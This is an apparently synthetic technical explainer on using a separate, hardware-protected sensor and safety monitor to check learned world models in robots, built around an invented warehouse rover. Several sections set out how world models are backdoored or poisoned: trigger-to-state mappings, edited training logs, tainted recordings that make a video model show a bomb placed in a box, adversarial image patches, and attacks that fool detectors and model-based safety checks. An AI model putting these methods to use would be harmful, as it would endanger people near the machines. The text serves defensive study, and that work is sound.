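# Hardware-rooted sensing as an independent check on learned world models in cyber-physical systems

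## What is a learned world model, and what would count as an independent check on it?

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant in which computers read sensors and drive physical equipment, such as a warehouse robot or a chemical plant with computer-controlled valves. More and more of these systems act on a learned world model, which is a trained model that turns observations, such as camera images, into an internal state and predicts how that state will change under possible actions. When the model is wrong, the machine can drive into something. Hardware-rooted sensing is one proposed safeguard. A second sensor sends its readings through hardware that the machine's ordinary software cannot alter, and a small program compares those readings with the model's state or with the commands that follow from it. If the two disagree badly enough, the program takes control away from the model.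 Researchers have mostly built and tested the parts of this safeguard separately, so it matters which parts they tested in each study and which they assumed would work.

### The control loop, and a rover

A cyber-physical system works in a loop. A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as light or pressure, into numbers. A controller, which is a learned or conventional program, uses those numbers to choose a command. An actuator, such as a motor, brake or valve, carries out the command. The surroundings change, the sensor registers the change, and the loop repeats. The speed of the loop varies widely. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained four real robots with a world model. Their four-legged robot took motor commands twenty times a second, while one of their robot arms took them twice a second.

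Because the loop runs through the physical world, an error can grow before anything corrects it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, point out that a perception model that is harmless on its own can become hazardous once it drives actuators. They also note that safety (protection against random faults) and security (protection against deliberate attack) are harder to separate in these systems. A lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can give the same false reading whether the cause is an attacker's laser pulse or a chance reflection.

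As an invented example, a wheeled rover carries bins along the aisles of a warehouse. An ordinary computer runs a world model on images from a forward-facing camera, plans a route and sends speed and steering commands to the motors. A much simpler sensor on the front bumper measures the distance to the nearest object straight ahead. Its cable runs only to a small protected processor. The example does not yet specify whether that processor can also stop the motors, because much depends on that choice.

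The camera half of the rover has a precedent in *DayDreamer*, where one of the four robots, a small wheeled machine, learned to drive to a goal position from camera images alone. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats that work as an early real-world case of control through a world model. The bumper sensor and its protected processor are additions for this example.

### The two parts of a world model

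A world model of the kind at issue has an encoder and a transition model. In the notation of Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, the encoder $e$ maps an observation $o_t$ at time $t$ to an internal state, and the transition model $f$ takes that state and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next state:

$$z_t = e(o_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

The internal, or latent, state $z_t$ is a short list of numbers. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) compressed each frame of a car-racing game into 32 numbers. For the rover, $o_t$ is a camera frame and $a_t$ might be "half a metre per second, straight on". No single number in $z_t$ has to represent the distance to the next pallet.

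The controller works only from these states, never from the image. Suppose a grey pallet stands on a grey floor and the encoder produces nearly the same state as for an empty aisle. The pallet is then missing from the information available to every later step. The transition model will predict a clear path, which is correct given the state it received.

Training does not rule this out. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) train both parts together to minimize the squared difference between the predicted next state and the state that the encoder computes from the actual next frame. The model produces both of these states, so if this were the only training signal, the encoder could map every image to the same constant, and the predictions would be perfect but useless. They prevent this failure, called collapse, with a second term that forces the states to spread out. They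 also recover physical quantities from the trained model's states, which shows that the states carry information about the scene. Still, a low prediction error is mainly evidence that the model's predictions are consistent with its own encodings.

Some world models predict whole images, which a person can inspect, but the images may mislead. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cites a benchmark study of video generators that found essentially no correlation between visual realism and physical accuracy. Other world models predict only internal states. According to Tran, when one of these fails, people can see the consequence but have no output to examine.

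### Two ways to use one

A world model can be used to train a controller on predicted sequences of events, which the literature calls imagined futures. From a recorded state, the controller proposes an action, the transition model predicts the next state, another network estimates the expected reward, and the process repeats. The training program then adjusts the controller towards actions that earned more reward in these sequences. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, calls this background planning. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), predicts 16 steps ahead and uses a separate network to estimate the reward beyond that point. Once trained, the controller chooses each action directly, without looking ahead.

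Maes and colleagues say this approach no longer needs the world model once training ends. That is only partly true of DreamerV3, because its controller takes the model's internal state as input, so the encoder has to keep running. In a rover built this way, an encoder error would affect the wheels immediately, while an error in the transition model would have caused the controller to learn bad behavior during training.

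The alternative is to search for actions at run time. The rover's computer encodes the current image and a picture of the goal, then draws a batch of random action sequences. It runs each sequence through the transition model and measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal state. It keeps the best few sequences, draws a new batch similar to them, and repeats the process. After some rounds, the rover carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again. This is the cross-entropy method inside model-predictive control, and most of the planners discussed here use it. For navigation data, *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports using a single round of 120 candidate sequences, with predictions extending two seconds ahead.

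The search has no contact with the outside world. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes the standard method as ranking plans only by the distance between internal states. If the pallet is missing from the state, a plan that runs through it scores no worse than a plan along an empty aisle, and may well rank higher because it is shorter. Replanning helps with errors that build up over a long prediction, because each new image resets the starting point. It does little for an encoder error, because the new image passes through the same encoder.

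*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a learned world model on robot arms in two laboratories. The model planned each arm's movements using a single uncalibrated camera and the arm's own record of its position. The arms reached a target location in every trial, but grasped a cup in only 65% of trials and a box in 25%, with ten trials per task in each laboratory. Nobody had tampered with the model, but it was sensitive to the camera's position, and the team tried positions by hand until one worked. Planning took 16 seconds per action, and the arm waited each time. Smaller models are far quicker (LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster than models built on large pretrained encoders), but a distance check that needs only one comparison can still run independently of the planner, many times between plans.

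### An untampered model can still be badly wrong

The clearest demonstration that a controller can succeed in a learned model and fail in the real environment is an old video game experiment. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a world model of a game in which the player dodges fireballs, and scored it by the number of time steps it survived, up to a limit of 2,100. They could adjust the randomness of the model's predictions. With very little randomness, the controller survived an average of 2,086 steps inside the model but only 193 in the real game, fewer than random play's 210. It scored well inside the model because the monsters there had stopped shooting. In other early runs, the controller found ways of moving that made half-formed fireballs disappear.

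The failure occurred without an attack, because training favoured whatever scored well in the model, and exploiting the model's errors scored very well. More randomness made those errors harder to exploit, and at the best setting the controller survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. But the researchers could identify that setting only by testing controllers in the real game, because the controller with the highest score in the model did worst in the game. This was one small game with a small model, and later methods are more robust. Still, when a controller is optimised against its own model's predictions, its score in the model cannot be the evidence that the model is right.

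### Protecting the model, and checking it

Computer security has good tools for a neighbouring problem, which is keeping the model's file and code as their supplier made them. Three terms come up constantly:

- A **root of trust** is the hardware and fixed code whose correctness everyone assumes and on which all other security claims rest. A secret key burnt into a chip, with the first few instructions the chip runs, is a common form.
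- A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory and devices the ordinary operating system cannot read or alter.
- **Attestation** is a signed statement by hardware about which code ran or which data it produced.

With these, the rover could refuse to start unless its world model matched, bit for bit, the file the supplier had signed. This is useful because it protects against someone swapping the file later. It doesn't help with the grey pallet, because the model in the signed file is the one that fails to detect it.

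A signature also doesn't help much if the supplier's file was bad to begin with. Riaño and colleagues built world models with a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) that passed the tests a buyer would run on ordinary data. The signature on such a file would still be valid. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about networks of robots and vehicles: "authentication does not equal trustworthiness". Trust in a machine on a network has to depend on its behaviour as well as its identity. The same reasoning applies to a model file, because confirming where it came from doesn't show that the model is accurate.

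Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, name two properties that a check on accuracy would examine. State integrity means that the represented current world matches the real one. Dynamics fidelity means that the predicted futures obey physical and causal constraints. The rover's bumper sensor can check state integrity directly, at least for the strip of floor ahead. It can check dynamics fidelity only late, because a prediction for two seconds ahead can't be compared with a measurement until those two seconds have passed, and by then the rover may have hit the pallet.

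### Three kinds of independence

A check can be independent in three ways. It can have independent evidence, which is a measurement from a different sensor that never passed through the camera or the encoder. It can have independent computation, which means the comparing program runs somewhere that an attacker who controls the main computer cannot reach. Or it can have independent authority, which is the power to stop the actuator whatever the main computer commands. A check can easily have one of these without the others, as the rover shows.

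A builder might save money by plugging the bumper sensor into the main computer. The reading is independent when it leaves the sensor, but malicious software on that computer can change 0.9 metres to 9 metres before the comparison, or ignore the result. Feeding the reading into the encoder along with the camera image is worse, because the reading is merged into the internal state and no separate figure remains to compare with that state. *DayDreamer* combines its sensors this way because a robot usually acts better on joint information. The check also depends on how much the sensor differs from the camera. A second camera beside the first provides separate evidence if a lens cracks, but hardly any if the problem is a grey pallet on a grey floor.

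Now suppose the protected processor runs a checking program that no attacker can touch, but the program's only input is the camera. The program might be a second copy of the world model, used to check whether the planned path is clear. The copy runs independently but relies on the same evidence, so it misses the pallet too. Liu and colleagues call the general case a predictive safety illusion, in which a confident, wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) contains a milder version. Its planner adds a penalty when a network reconstructs the predicted states poorly, a sign that the plan leads into unfamiliar territory. This is a sensible guard against strange states, but it misses a pallet that the encoder has turned into an ordinary empty aisle, because the test treats that state as familiar.

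A device can also have the authority to stop a machine without having any information about the machine's surroundings. Many machines carry a relay that cuts motor power if the main computer stops sending a regular "still running" signal. The relay can halt the rover, but it has no information about pallets. If the computer is working normally but is wrong about a pallet, it will keep sending the signal until the collision.

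The most tempting incomplete check has evidence and computation but no authority to stop the rover. The bumper sensor reports to the protected processor, which finds an object 0.9 metres ahead and sends a signed warning to the main computer. If the main computer is uncompromised and responds in time, the rover stops. If an attacker controls it, the rover hits the pallet, and the warning serves only as a record of the accident. To prevent this, the protected processor needs a line to the motor power or the brake that the main computer cannot override.

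With that line in place, the rover has all three. The program on the protected processor is then a safety monitor, a small program that decides whether the main controller may keep control. It can hand over to a fallback controller, which on the rover only needs to brake to a stop. Feng and colleagues call for hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands during operation, and Tran lists "runtime monitors with intervention authority" among the assurances that do not depend on testing a model's behaviour beforehand. Both are recommendations, from a survey and a policy primer, and give little information on how well any particular monitor performs.

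The design also shifts trust from the world model to the sensor and the protected processor. If a rover's bumper sensor overrides its world model, the rover will stop for a pallet the camera missed, but it will also stop for a strip of loose packing tape hanging in front of the sensor. Anyone who can falsify the distance reading or get into the protected processor can interfere with the braking.

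## How can a world model be poisoned or manipulated?

The warehouse rover's world model depends on recordings that somebody collected, a file that somebody supplied, and camera images that arrive while the rover drives. An attacker who controls any one of these can change what the rover does. Some attacks only make a machine fail at its task, while others make it take a specific action the attacker chose in advance. The 2026 studies that demonstrate these attacks ran their experiments almost entirely in simulation or on recorded data, so their numbers warrant some caution.

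### Altered training data

A robot's owner may fine-tune a purchased world model by training it further on data from the robot's own site. Each entry in the rover's log would hold a state, a command and the state that followed. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies an attacker who can edit such a log, for example through a compromised logging service, but cannot touch the model itself. The attacker changes only the state that followed, in a limited share of the entries. If the edited entries showed the rover stopping sooner than it did, the fine-tuned model would predict braking distances that are too short.

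This can work because a few small errors in the right places can change which action sequence the planner scores highest and picks, while barely changing the prediction error that a quality test averages over many entries. The attacker therefore aims for a version of the world model that stays close to accurate dynamics but leads the planner to poor choices, and edits the log so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the model towards that version.

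The attack sharply reduced the performance of two planning systems, TD-MPC2 and DINO-WM, on simulated control tasks, and the defences that Hu and colleagues tried did not prevent this. Some of these defences examine the residual, which is the difference between a measured value and the model's prediction. But the attack keeps its edits close in size to the clean model's usual errors, so a threshold strict enough to catch them would probably also reject a lot of clean data. These defences were not designed for this attack, and a defender who knew about it might do better. The attacker in the main experiments also had extensive access, including to the model's weights, and edited encoded internal states. Hu and colleagues offer only initial evidence on attacks that edit raw camera images.

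Purchased data can also carry an attack. Robot developers have begun to use world models to generate training examples. A model such as Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 takes a video frame and a written instruction and produces a video of a robot following the instruction. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha et al., 2026) considers a company that sells recordings of human-controlled robots. The recordings show only safe behaviour, and a robot trained directly on them would behave safely. But the seller has altered the frames too slightly for anyone to notice, and when the buyer feeds them into a world model, the alterations override the buyer's instruction. If the buyer asks for a video of a robot arm putting a toy in a gift box, the generated video shows the arm putting a bomb in the box instead.

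The attack's success rate depended heavily on the scene. Rathbun and colleagues tested nine dangerous objects, with 20 videos per object in each setting, and judged the videos by eye. When the camera position differed slightly from the one in the model's training data and the instruction was vague, the attack succeeded in 42% of videos on average across the objects, ranging from all 20 videos for a gun to one in 20 for a bottle of oil. With the camera position from the training data and a specific instruction, the average was 4%. A buyer can write specific instructions, but the seller chooses the scenes and camera positions.

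This experiment stopped at generating videos. Cosmos still produced impossible grasps and objects that appeared from nowhere, and Rathbun and colleagues judged the output too poor to train a robot controller without much more engineering. They did carry a different attack through to a finished controller in a simple simulated navigation task, with DINO-WM as the training environment. The attacker corrupted 5% of the starting states so that the model's predictions from those states failed after almost any action except the one the attacker had chosen. A controller that learns by trial and error will therefore learn to take that action. The finished controller performed its task as well as an untampered one until the attacker's trigger appeared in its input, and then it headed for the bottom-right corner.

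### A poisoned model file

In the attack Riaño and colleagues describe, the attacker only releases a finished world model and has no access to the buyer's training. The buyer chooses the task, defines the reward, trains a new controller or runs a standard planner, and tests the result, all with clean data. The trigger, by default a red patch in the camera image, never appears in that data. When the patch appears after deployment, the controller still carries out the attacker's action.

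The buyer's own training produces this behaviour. With the encoder $e$ and transition model $f$ as before, the poisoned model has these properties:

$$e(\text{image with trigger}) \approx z^*, \qquad f(z^*, a^*) \approx z^*, \qquad f(z^*, a) \approx z^{\text{trap}} \ \text{ for } a \neq a^*$$

Here $a^*$ is the attacker's action, $z^*$ is an internal state that also occurs in normal operation, and $z^{\text{trap}}$ is a low-value state that the model predicts will be hard to escape. The controller learns by trying out actions in the model's predicted futures. In those futures, taking $a^*$ at $z^*$ keeps the situation stable, while the other actions lead to $z^{\text{trap}}$. The controller therefore learns to choose $a^*$ at $z^*$ through its ordinary training. The trigger matters only later, when the encoder maps a triggered image to $z^*$ and the controller chooses $a^*$.

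A planner has no training phase to exploit, so the version of the attack for planners distorts the scores the model gives candidate plans. When the trigger is present, plans that begin with the attacker's action score best, so the planner's search finds them. Changing the planner's settings after the model's release didn't help much. In every configuration Riaño and colleagues tried on a simulated reaching arm, at least 81% of the steps with the trigger present followed the attacker's direction.

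They tested the attack on trained controllers with DreamerV3 and the attack on planners with LeWorldModel. The DreamerV3 rows below give the score per episode, and the LeWorldModel rows give the success rate.

| Task | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk (DreamerV3) | 958 | 961 | 42 |
| Cheetah run (DreamerV3) | 874 | 861 | 1 |
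| Quadruped walk (DreamerV3) | 697 | 519 | 209 |
| Walker run (DreamerV3) | 491 | 445 | 40 |
| Reacher (LeWorldModel) | 81% | 78% | 11% |
| TwoRoom (LeWorldModel) | 88% | 87% | 29% |
| PushT (LeWorldModel) | 90% | 82% | 1% |
| Cube (LeWorldModel) | 72% | 67% | 25% |

With the trigger present, the attacker's action replaced the correct one in 100% of steps on Walker walk and Cheetah run, and in 95% on Reacher. Without the trigger, performance fell most on Quadruped walk, where the controller kept roughly 75% of its normal score. The trigger patch had almost no effect on controllers built on unpoisoned models, so the patch alone does not explain the failures.

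Walker run was a harder test because the attacker had prepared the model for walking, but the buyer then trained the controller to run. Four of the six joints followed the attacker's target, while the other two moved in the opposite direction. The attacker lost some control over the machine, but the score still fell from 445 to 40.

A buyer would have trouble noticing any of this beforehand. Riaño and colleagues compared four poisoned models with seven clean ones on tests that a buyer might run, such as measuring the accuracy of reconstructed images and one-step predictions. Three of the four poisoned models fell within the normal range. The fourth stood out clearly, but an attacker can run the same tests and release only a model that passes. Tests on clean data cover the conditions under which the attacker trained the model to behave normally.

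Retraining on clean data has the same weakness. On Reacher, fine-tuning cut the share of steps that followed the attacker's direction from 95% to 39%. The attacker could no longer steer the arm reliably but could still disable it, since the arm succeeded in only 8% of attempts with the trigger present, against 81% without it. For the DreamerV3 walker, ordinary fine-tuning left the hijack rate at 100%. Much more aggressive retraining removed the backdoor but also reduced the walker's performance by nearly a third. It had scored 961 before the repair, and afterward it scored 670 without the trigger and 648 with it.

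*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses an object, a magenta sphere in the simulated scene, as the trigger. The machine's ordinary camera picks it up, so the attacker never has to edit an image after deployment. But the attacker needs to know more in advance, because the attack retrains the world model around one particular controller, which the buyer must then use.

Huang and colleagues measured the typical gap between each component of the executed action and the attacker's target. The gap was smallest, at 0.026, for an agent called R2-Dreamer on two simulated control tasks, compared with 0.952 for the same agent without the backdoor. The attack was much less precise on two sets of robot-arm tasks, where the gap was around 0.3. In every setting, the poisoned agents kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance when the sphere was absent.

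The sphere was in view for only about 16% of each episode, but its effect often lasted longer. In two DreamerV3 tasks, the controller continued in the attacker's direction for the rest of the episode, and in two others the effect faded gradually. TD-MPC2 mostly recovered. On the control tasks, its gap from the attacker's target was 0.217 with the sphere in view and 0.866 afterwards, close to the 0.880 of an unpoisoned agent. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on TD-MPC2 to its limited memory of the trigger. They had deliberately trained for this persistence. In the attack by Riaño and colleagues, normal behaviour returned when the patch disappeared.

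Three adapted defences helped only partly. Removing parts of the network that were inactive on clean data, then retraining, greatly shortened the after-effect, but the attacker still had control while the sphere was visible. Another defence reduced the agent's normal performance by a third without weakening the attack. These results come from a single task, and each condition in the study had only ten episodes.

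### Manipulated inputs at run time

An attacker may also change the inputs while the machine is running, without altering the data or the model. *TRAP* (2026) describes an image patch that changes how DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 rank possible futures. Liu and colleagues point out that most of the predicted futures can stay plausible as long as a dangerous one ranks above the safer alternatives. According to Huang and colleagues, this attack needs digital access to the image stream, so attacking with a sticker on a warehouse shelf would be a different and harder problem.

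Some newer models, called world-action models, output a predicted future and an action together. A monitor could inspect the predicted future as a safety check before the robot moves. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested whether small changes to the camera image could alter the action while leaving the predicted future mostly intact. In its most striking result, task success in simulation fell from 96.5% to 43.1%. However, the variant tested produces no predicted future at run time, so this result doesn't show whether a monitor could have noticed the attack.

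Two of the variants expose a predicted future. When the attack also tried to keep that future unchanged, success fell from 98.1% to 63.0% in one variant and from 98.4% to 67.0% in the other. Random noise of the same strength reduced success to 71.0% and 75.2%, so most of the drop came from general sensitivity to noise, and the targeted attack added about eight percentage points to the drop. Trying to preserve the predicted future reduced its average shift by only about 7% compared with an attack that ignored it.

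Even so, the study's results are a good reason to distrust this kind of monitor. The action changed more in failed runs than in successful runs, but the changes in the predicted future overlapped a lot between the two groups. A monitor that checked only the predicted future would have had trouble telling failed runs from successful ones.

The reverse attack, which corrupts the predicted future, matters only if the system's action depends on that prediction. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) compared three systems that differed in how much their actions depended on it. In one, the action did not use the predicted images, and corrupting them had no effect on the action. In the planner whose actions depended most on the prediction, the attack caused task failures, though it was tested on only one task, with 20 episodes at each attack strength.

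World models for driving can generate video from inputs other than camera images, such as a detailed road map and boxes that mark each vehicle's position and size. In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) used full access to a model's weights to alter its internal encoding of these inputs. The videos kept most of their visual quality but could gain or lose vehicles, or show lanes in the wrong place. For the more advanced of the two models tested, human judges found the intended change in 55% of cases, while GPT-5 found it in only 30%. The gap matters if a developer plans to screen generated videos automatically.

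When Guo and colleagues used the altered videos as training data, object detection became about 4% worse and planning about 20% worse. The planning test was open-loop, meaning the planner's output never steered a vehicle, so it can't show how many collisions would follow.

### How far the simulation results carry over

The greatest uncertainty is whether the triggers would work outside simulation. Riaño and colleagues did not test a printed or photographed trigger. The magenta sphere is physical only in that the simulator draws it as part of the scene, and it passes through other objects. With a real camera, glare, blur or changing light might stop the encoder from mapping the image to the attacker's chosen state. Li and colleagues deliberately did not test *BadWAM* on physical robots, because they could not limit in advance what a hijacked arm might do.

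Very faint triggers caused problems for the attacker even in simulation. When Riaño and colleagues used a weak noise pattern, the encoder could not reliably separate triggered images from clean ones. The poisoned model's success rate without the trigger fell to 45% on average and varied widely between training runs, so a buyer might well have rejected it. But changing the colour of the robot's own body worked about as well as the red patch. An attacker may need a conspicuous trigger, but a warehouse contains many conspicuous objects that nobody would question.

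Other parts of the attacks depend less on the simulator. A poisoned file contains the same weights wherever it runs, and a buyer's clean tests would miss the trigger on a real rover for the same reason they miss it in simulation. Rathbun and colleagues also distorted the predictions of a two-billion-parameter Cosmos model on recordings of real robots, although they did not train a controller on the results. Their attacks on generated videos worked better under slightly unfamiliar conditions, which deployed machines routinely encounter.

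The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed on a deployed machine. But the finding about model files probably holds outside simulation: a buyer can train and test only on clean data and still end up with a controller that an attacker can manipulate.

### When the model checks its own plan

Suppose the rover's builder adds a safety check that runs every planned command through the world model and blocks any command that the model predicts will cause a collision. Several published methods work along these lines. SafeDreamer, for example, adds up the predicted safety costs of imagined futures. The check is reasonable if the model is accurate and has not been tampered with, but an error that affects both the plan and the check produces the predictive safety illusion mentioned earlier.

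At $z^*$, the poisoned model predicts that the attacker's action will keep the situation stable, so a safety check that relies on the model would approve it. If the rover's fallback is to brake, the model predicts that braking will lead to $z^{\text{trap}}$, and a check that treats such low-value states as dangerous would block the brake. Riaño and colleagues did not test such a check, but the outcome follows from the properties they built into the model.

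An attacker can mislead a world model without using a poisoned file. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot near a glass door that has an adversarial sticker beside it. The sticker corrupts the robot's internal state, the safety model predicts three seconds of clear space, and the robot drives into the glass. The prediction may be fully consistent with the corrupted state it started from. Liu and colleagues also describe other ways to cause the same failure, such as corrupting the predicted dynamics, changing the rules that the safety check applies, or making the model overconfident in unfamiliar conditions.

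One proposed metric is how often an action that the model predicted to be safe turns out to be unsafe. This is a better test of a safety check than the main controller's success rate, but it requires a record of what happened that did not come from the model. A simulator provides that record automatically, while on a real rover it has to come from a sensor.

### What a check needs

A second world model from a different supplier probably won't contain the same backdoor, but if it uses the same camera, it is still exposed to manipulated images. Li and colleagues found that attacks prepared on one variant of their world-action models and used on another came within 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points of attacks prepared directly on the second. The variants were closely related, so a less similar model might resist such attacks better, though it would still be limited by what the shared camera can detect.

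Another option is to compare the model's prediction with the encoded next camera image. Riaño and colleagues call this promising, but note that it can raise an alarm only after the first hijacked action. It would probably do even worse against their own attack, because the encoder produces $z^*$ as long as the trigger stays in view, and $z^*$ is also the state that the model predicted. The two would differ when the trigger first appeared, then match closely for as long as the hijack lasted.

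The comparison needs a measurement that never passes through the encoder. Suppose the poisoned rover is driving at 0.5 metres per second towards a pallet 0.9 metres away, which it will hit in 1.8 seconds. The bumper sensor's distance reading shrinks during that time, whatever internal state the encoder produces. A monitor that uses this reading only has to detect that the rover is too close to something. It can do this without recognising the trigger or establishing that there was an attack. However, it would miss a hijack that sends the rover down the wrong but empty aisle, because that would not affect the distance reading. An attacker who can physically spoof the bumper sensor is a separate problem.

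The check also needs a safe action of its own. Riaño and colleagues tried a detector that blends each camera image with clean ones and measures how much the encoder's output changes. It identified the red patch perfectly. After they modified the attack, the detector did no better than chance, and the attack still hijacked 96% of triggered episodes. Even a perfect detector would not be enough for the rover, because a controller has to output some command at every step and the poisoned model cannot supply a better one while the trigger is in view.

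For the rover, the obvious substitute is to brake, using a fallback controller that takes no input from the world model. The fallback has to keep control even after the camera image looks normal again, because the main controller may still be hijacked. In the TrojanWorld experiments, some controllers continued to follow the attacker after the sphere was gone.

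## How can hardware vouch for a sensor reading?

The monitor on the rover's protected processor needs the distance to whatever is straight ahead. That reading passes through several components between the pallet and the monitor, and it could be changed at any of them. Trusted hardware can protect the later part of this path well but can do very little about the beginning.

### The path of a range reading

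Suppose the bumper sensor uses ultrasound. It sends out a short pulse and calculates the distance from the echo's delay. A pallet 0.9 metres away returns the echo after about five milliseconds.

| Step | What happens | What could alter the reading | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing element | A small microphone picks up the echo | Hanging tape, a soft surface, an attacker's own pulses | Nothing digital; a different type of sensor may help |
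| Analogue circuit | An amplifier turns the echo into a clean voltage pulse | Electrical interference, a failing part | Shielding, a sealed housing |
| Digitisation | A timer turns the delay into a number, 900 millimetres | Wrong calibration, changed settings | Settings that software cannot change after start-up |
| Bus | A few wires carry the number to a processor | Another device on the wires, or a person who taps them | A signature added inside the sensor |
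| Driver | A program collects the number | Malware in the operating system, bugs | A driver on the protected side, or a fixed circuit in its place |
| Memory | The number waits until a program needs it | Other programs, devices that write to memory directly | Hardware access rules, or a signature |
| Checking program | The monitor compares the number with a limit | A modified program, a value swapped just before use | Attestation of the program, hardware that releases only verified values |

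Attackers and researchers have interfered with the middle of this path, and *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) lists several cases. In one, commands injected on a drone's bus changed its sensors' operating modes and sampling rates. In another, a helper program on Android phones let malicious apps insert sensor events that other apps then used. On many robots, drivers also pass readings to middleware, which Feng and colleagues describe as the layer between the hardware and the decision-making programs.

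### Stuxnet and replayed readings

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged uranium enrichment centrifuges in Iran by changing their speed. Meanwhile, it replayed data from normal operation to the plant's operators, so their screens showed a stable process. This account comes from *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025), which summarises the attack secondhand.

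A replayed reading is harder to catch than an invented one because it was once correct, so it has the right range and the right amount of noise. If the plant's sensors had signed their readings, the recordings would have carried valid signatures too.

Many plants do not use signatures. According to Malikussaid and Sutiyo, Modbus (1979) and DNP3 (1993) still connect equipment in many facilities. Neither protocol can verify who sent a message or whether an attacker changed it on the way.

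### Giving the sensor to the protected side

One way to protect a sensor reading is to keep ordinary software away from the sensor. Many ARM processors include a trusted execution environment called TrustZone. The ordinary operating system runs in its "normal world" and the protected code in its "secure world", as Hasan and Mohan explain in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023). A hardware setting can reserve a peripheral, such as the sensor's port, for the secure world.

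Liu, Saroiu and colleagues tried this with a GPS receiver in *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012) and found that a partial assignment is not enough. They could route the receiver's interrupts, which signal that new data have arrived, into the secure world. But their development board did not reserve the serial port itself for the secure world, so ordinary software could still reach the port's controls and switch the interrupts off. As a workaround, the secure world kept control and read the port continuously until it had a complete position.

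They also built a version for ordinary PC processors, where a hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems side by side) assigned the port to a protected virtual machine. When the main operating system tried to use the port, it got the same response as if nothing were plugged in. Rerouting the interrupts took fewer than 100 lines of code.

Switching between the two worlds takes time. Hasan and Mohan tested a small rover whose controller had 200 milliseconds to issue four motor commands. When the secure world checked all four, the controller needed 261 milliseconds. A monitor that reads one distance would switch less often. The warehouse rover avoids switching by using a separate processor, which costs more.

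Access rules must also be correct at every point the reading passes through. Noori and Shepherd cite a flaw in Qualcomm's protected environment that let one trusted program read data from a sensor bus that another program had opened.

### The signed message

Sometimes a reading has to cross software or wires that the builder does not trust. A signature cannot prevent changes there, but it makes them detectable. A complete signed message would look like this:

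$$m = (d,\ v,\ s,\ h,\ n,\ t), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m)$$

- $d$ identifies the device, and $v$ is the value, here 0.9 metres.
- $s$ records the sensor's settings.
- $h$ is a fingerprint of the code that produced the reading, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
- $n$ is the challenge, a random number that the checking program picks anew for each request.
- $t$ is the time of the measurement.
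- $k$ is a secret key inside the device, and $\sigma$ is the resulting signature.

This list combines fields from several of the systems described below, none of which signs exactly this set. If malware changes 0.9 to 9, the signature no longer matches and the monitor rejects the message. Malware can still block the message, so the monitor has to treat a missing reading as a reason to stop.

The signed message includes the sensor's settings because a reading can be meaningless without them. Liu, Saroiu and colleagues point out that some GPS receivers have a simulation mode that reports made-up positions. A signature over the position alone would be valid even if the position were simulated, so they sign the reading and the settings together so that nobody can separate them.

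The challenge and the time protect against replay. Suppose the builder leaves both out and signs only $(d, v, s, h)$. An attacker on the main computer records a message that reports 9 metres while the rover faces an empty aisle. Because the signature never expires, the attacker can resend the message when the pallet is 0.9 metres away, and the monitor will accept it.

If a message includes the time but no challenge, the monitor can reject it for being too old. But the monitor has to allow some delay, and a replay within that allowance still works. The sensor's and monitor's clocks also have to agree. If the attacker can set the sensor's clock an hour ahead while the aisle is empty, the messages recorded then will look fresh an hour later.

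If the message includes the challenge but no timestamp, the monitor can reject old recordings because they contain the wrong random number, but an attacker can still delay a genuine answer. For example, the monitor might send its challenge when the pallet is 1.9 metres away and the rover is driving towards it at 0.5 metres per second. If the attacker holds the answer for two seconds, the monitor receives a valid reading of 1.9 metres when the pallet is only 0.9 metres ahead. A timestamp in the message would expose the delay. Alternatively, the monitor could time the exchange and reject any answer that takes longer than, say, 50 milliseconds. This is probably better for a sensor on the same machine, since it needs only one clock.

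### Keys from variation in the chip

This depends on the key $k$ staying secret. Devices have traditionally stored such keys in permanent memory, where an attacker with physical access to the chip may be able to extract them. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, so the device doesn't have to store one.

In *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026) look most closely at the variety that uses SRAM, a type of memory that most digital chips already contain. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on slight mismatches between its transistors. The pattern differs from chip to chip but largely repeats each time the same chip starts, so the device can rebuild its key from it at start-up.

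The bits don't repeat perfectly, because temperature, supply voltage and ageing flip some of them. A signing key must be identical every time, so a practical design needs error correction. One study reviewed by Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi found that most cells stayed stable across a wide temperature range, which is encouraging for a rover that drives in and out of a cold store. If the correction failed, the rover's monitor would reject every reading and the rover would stop.

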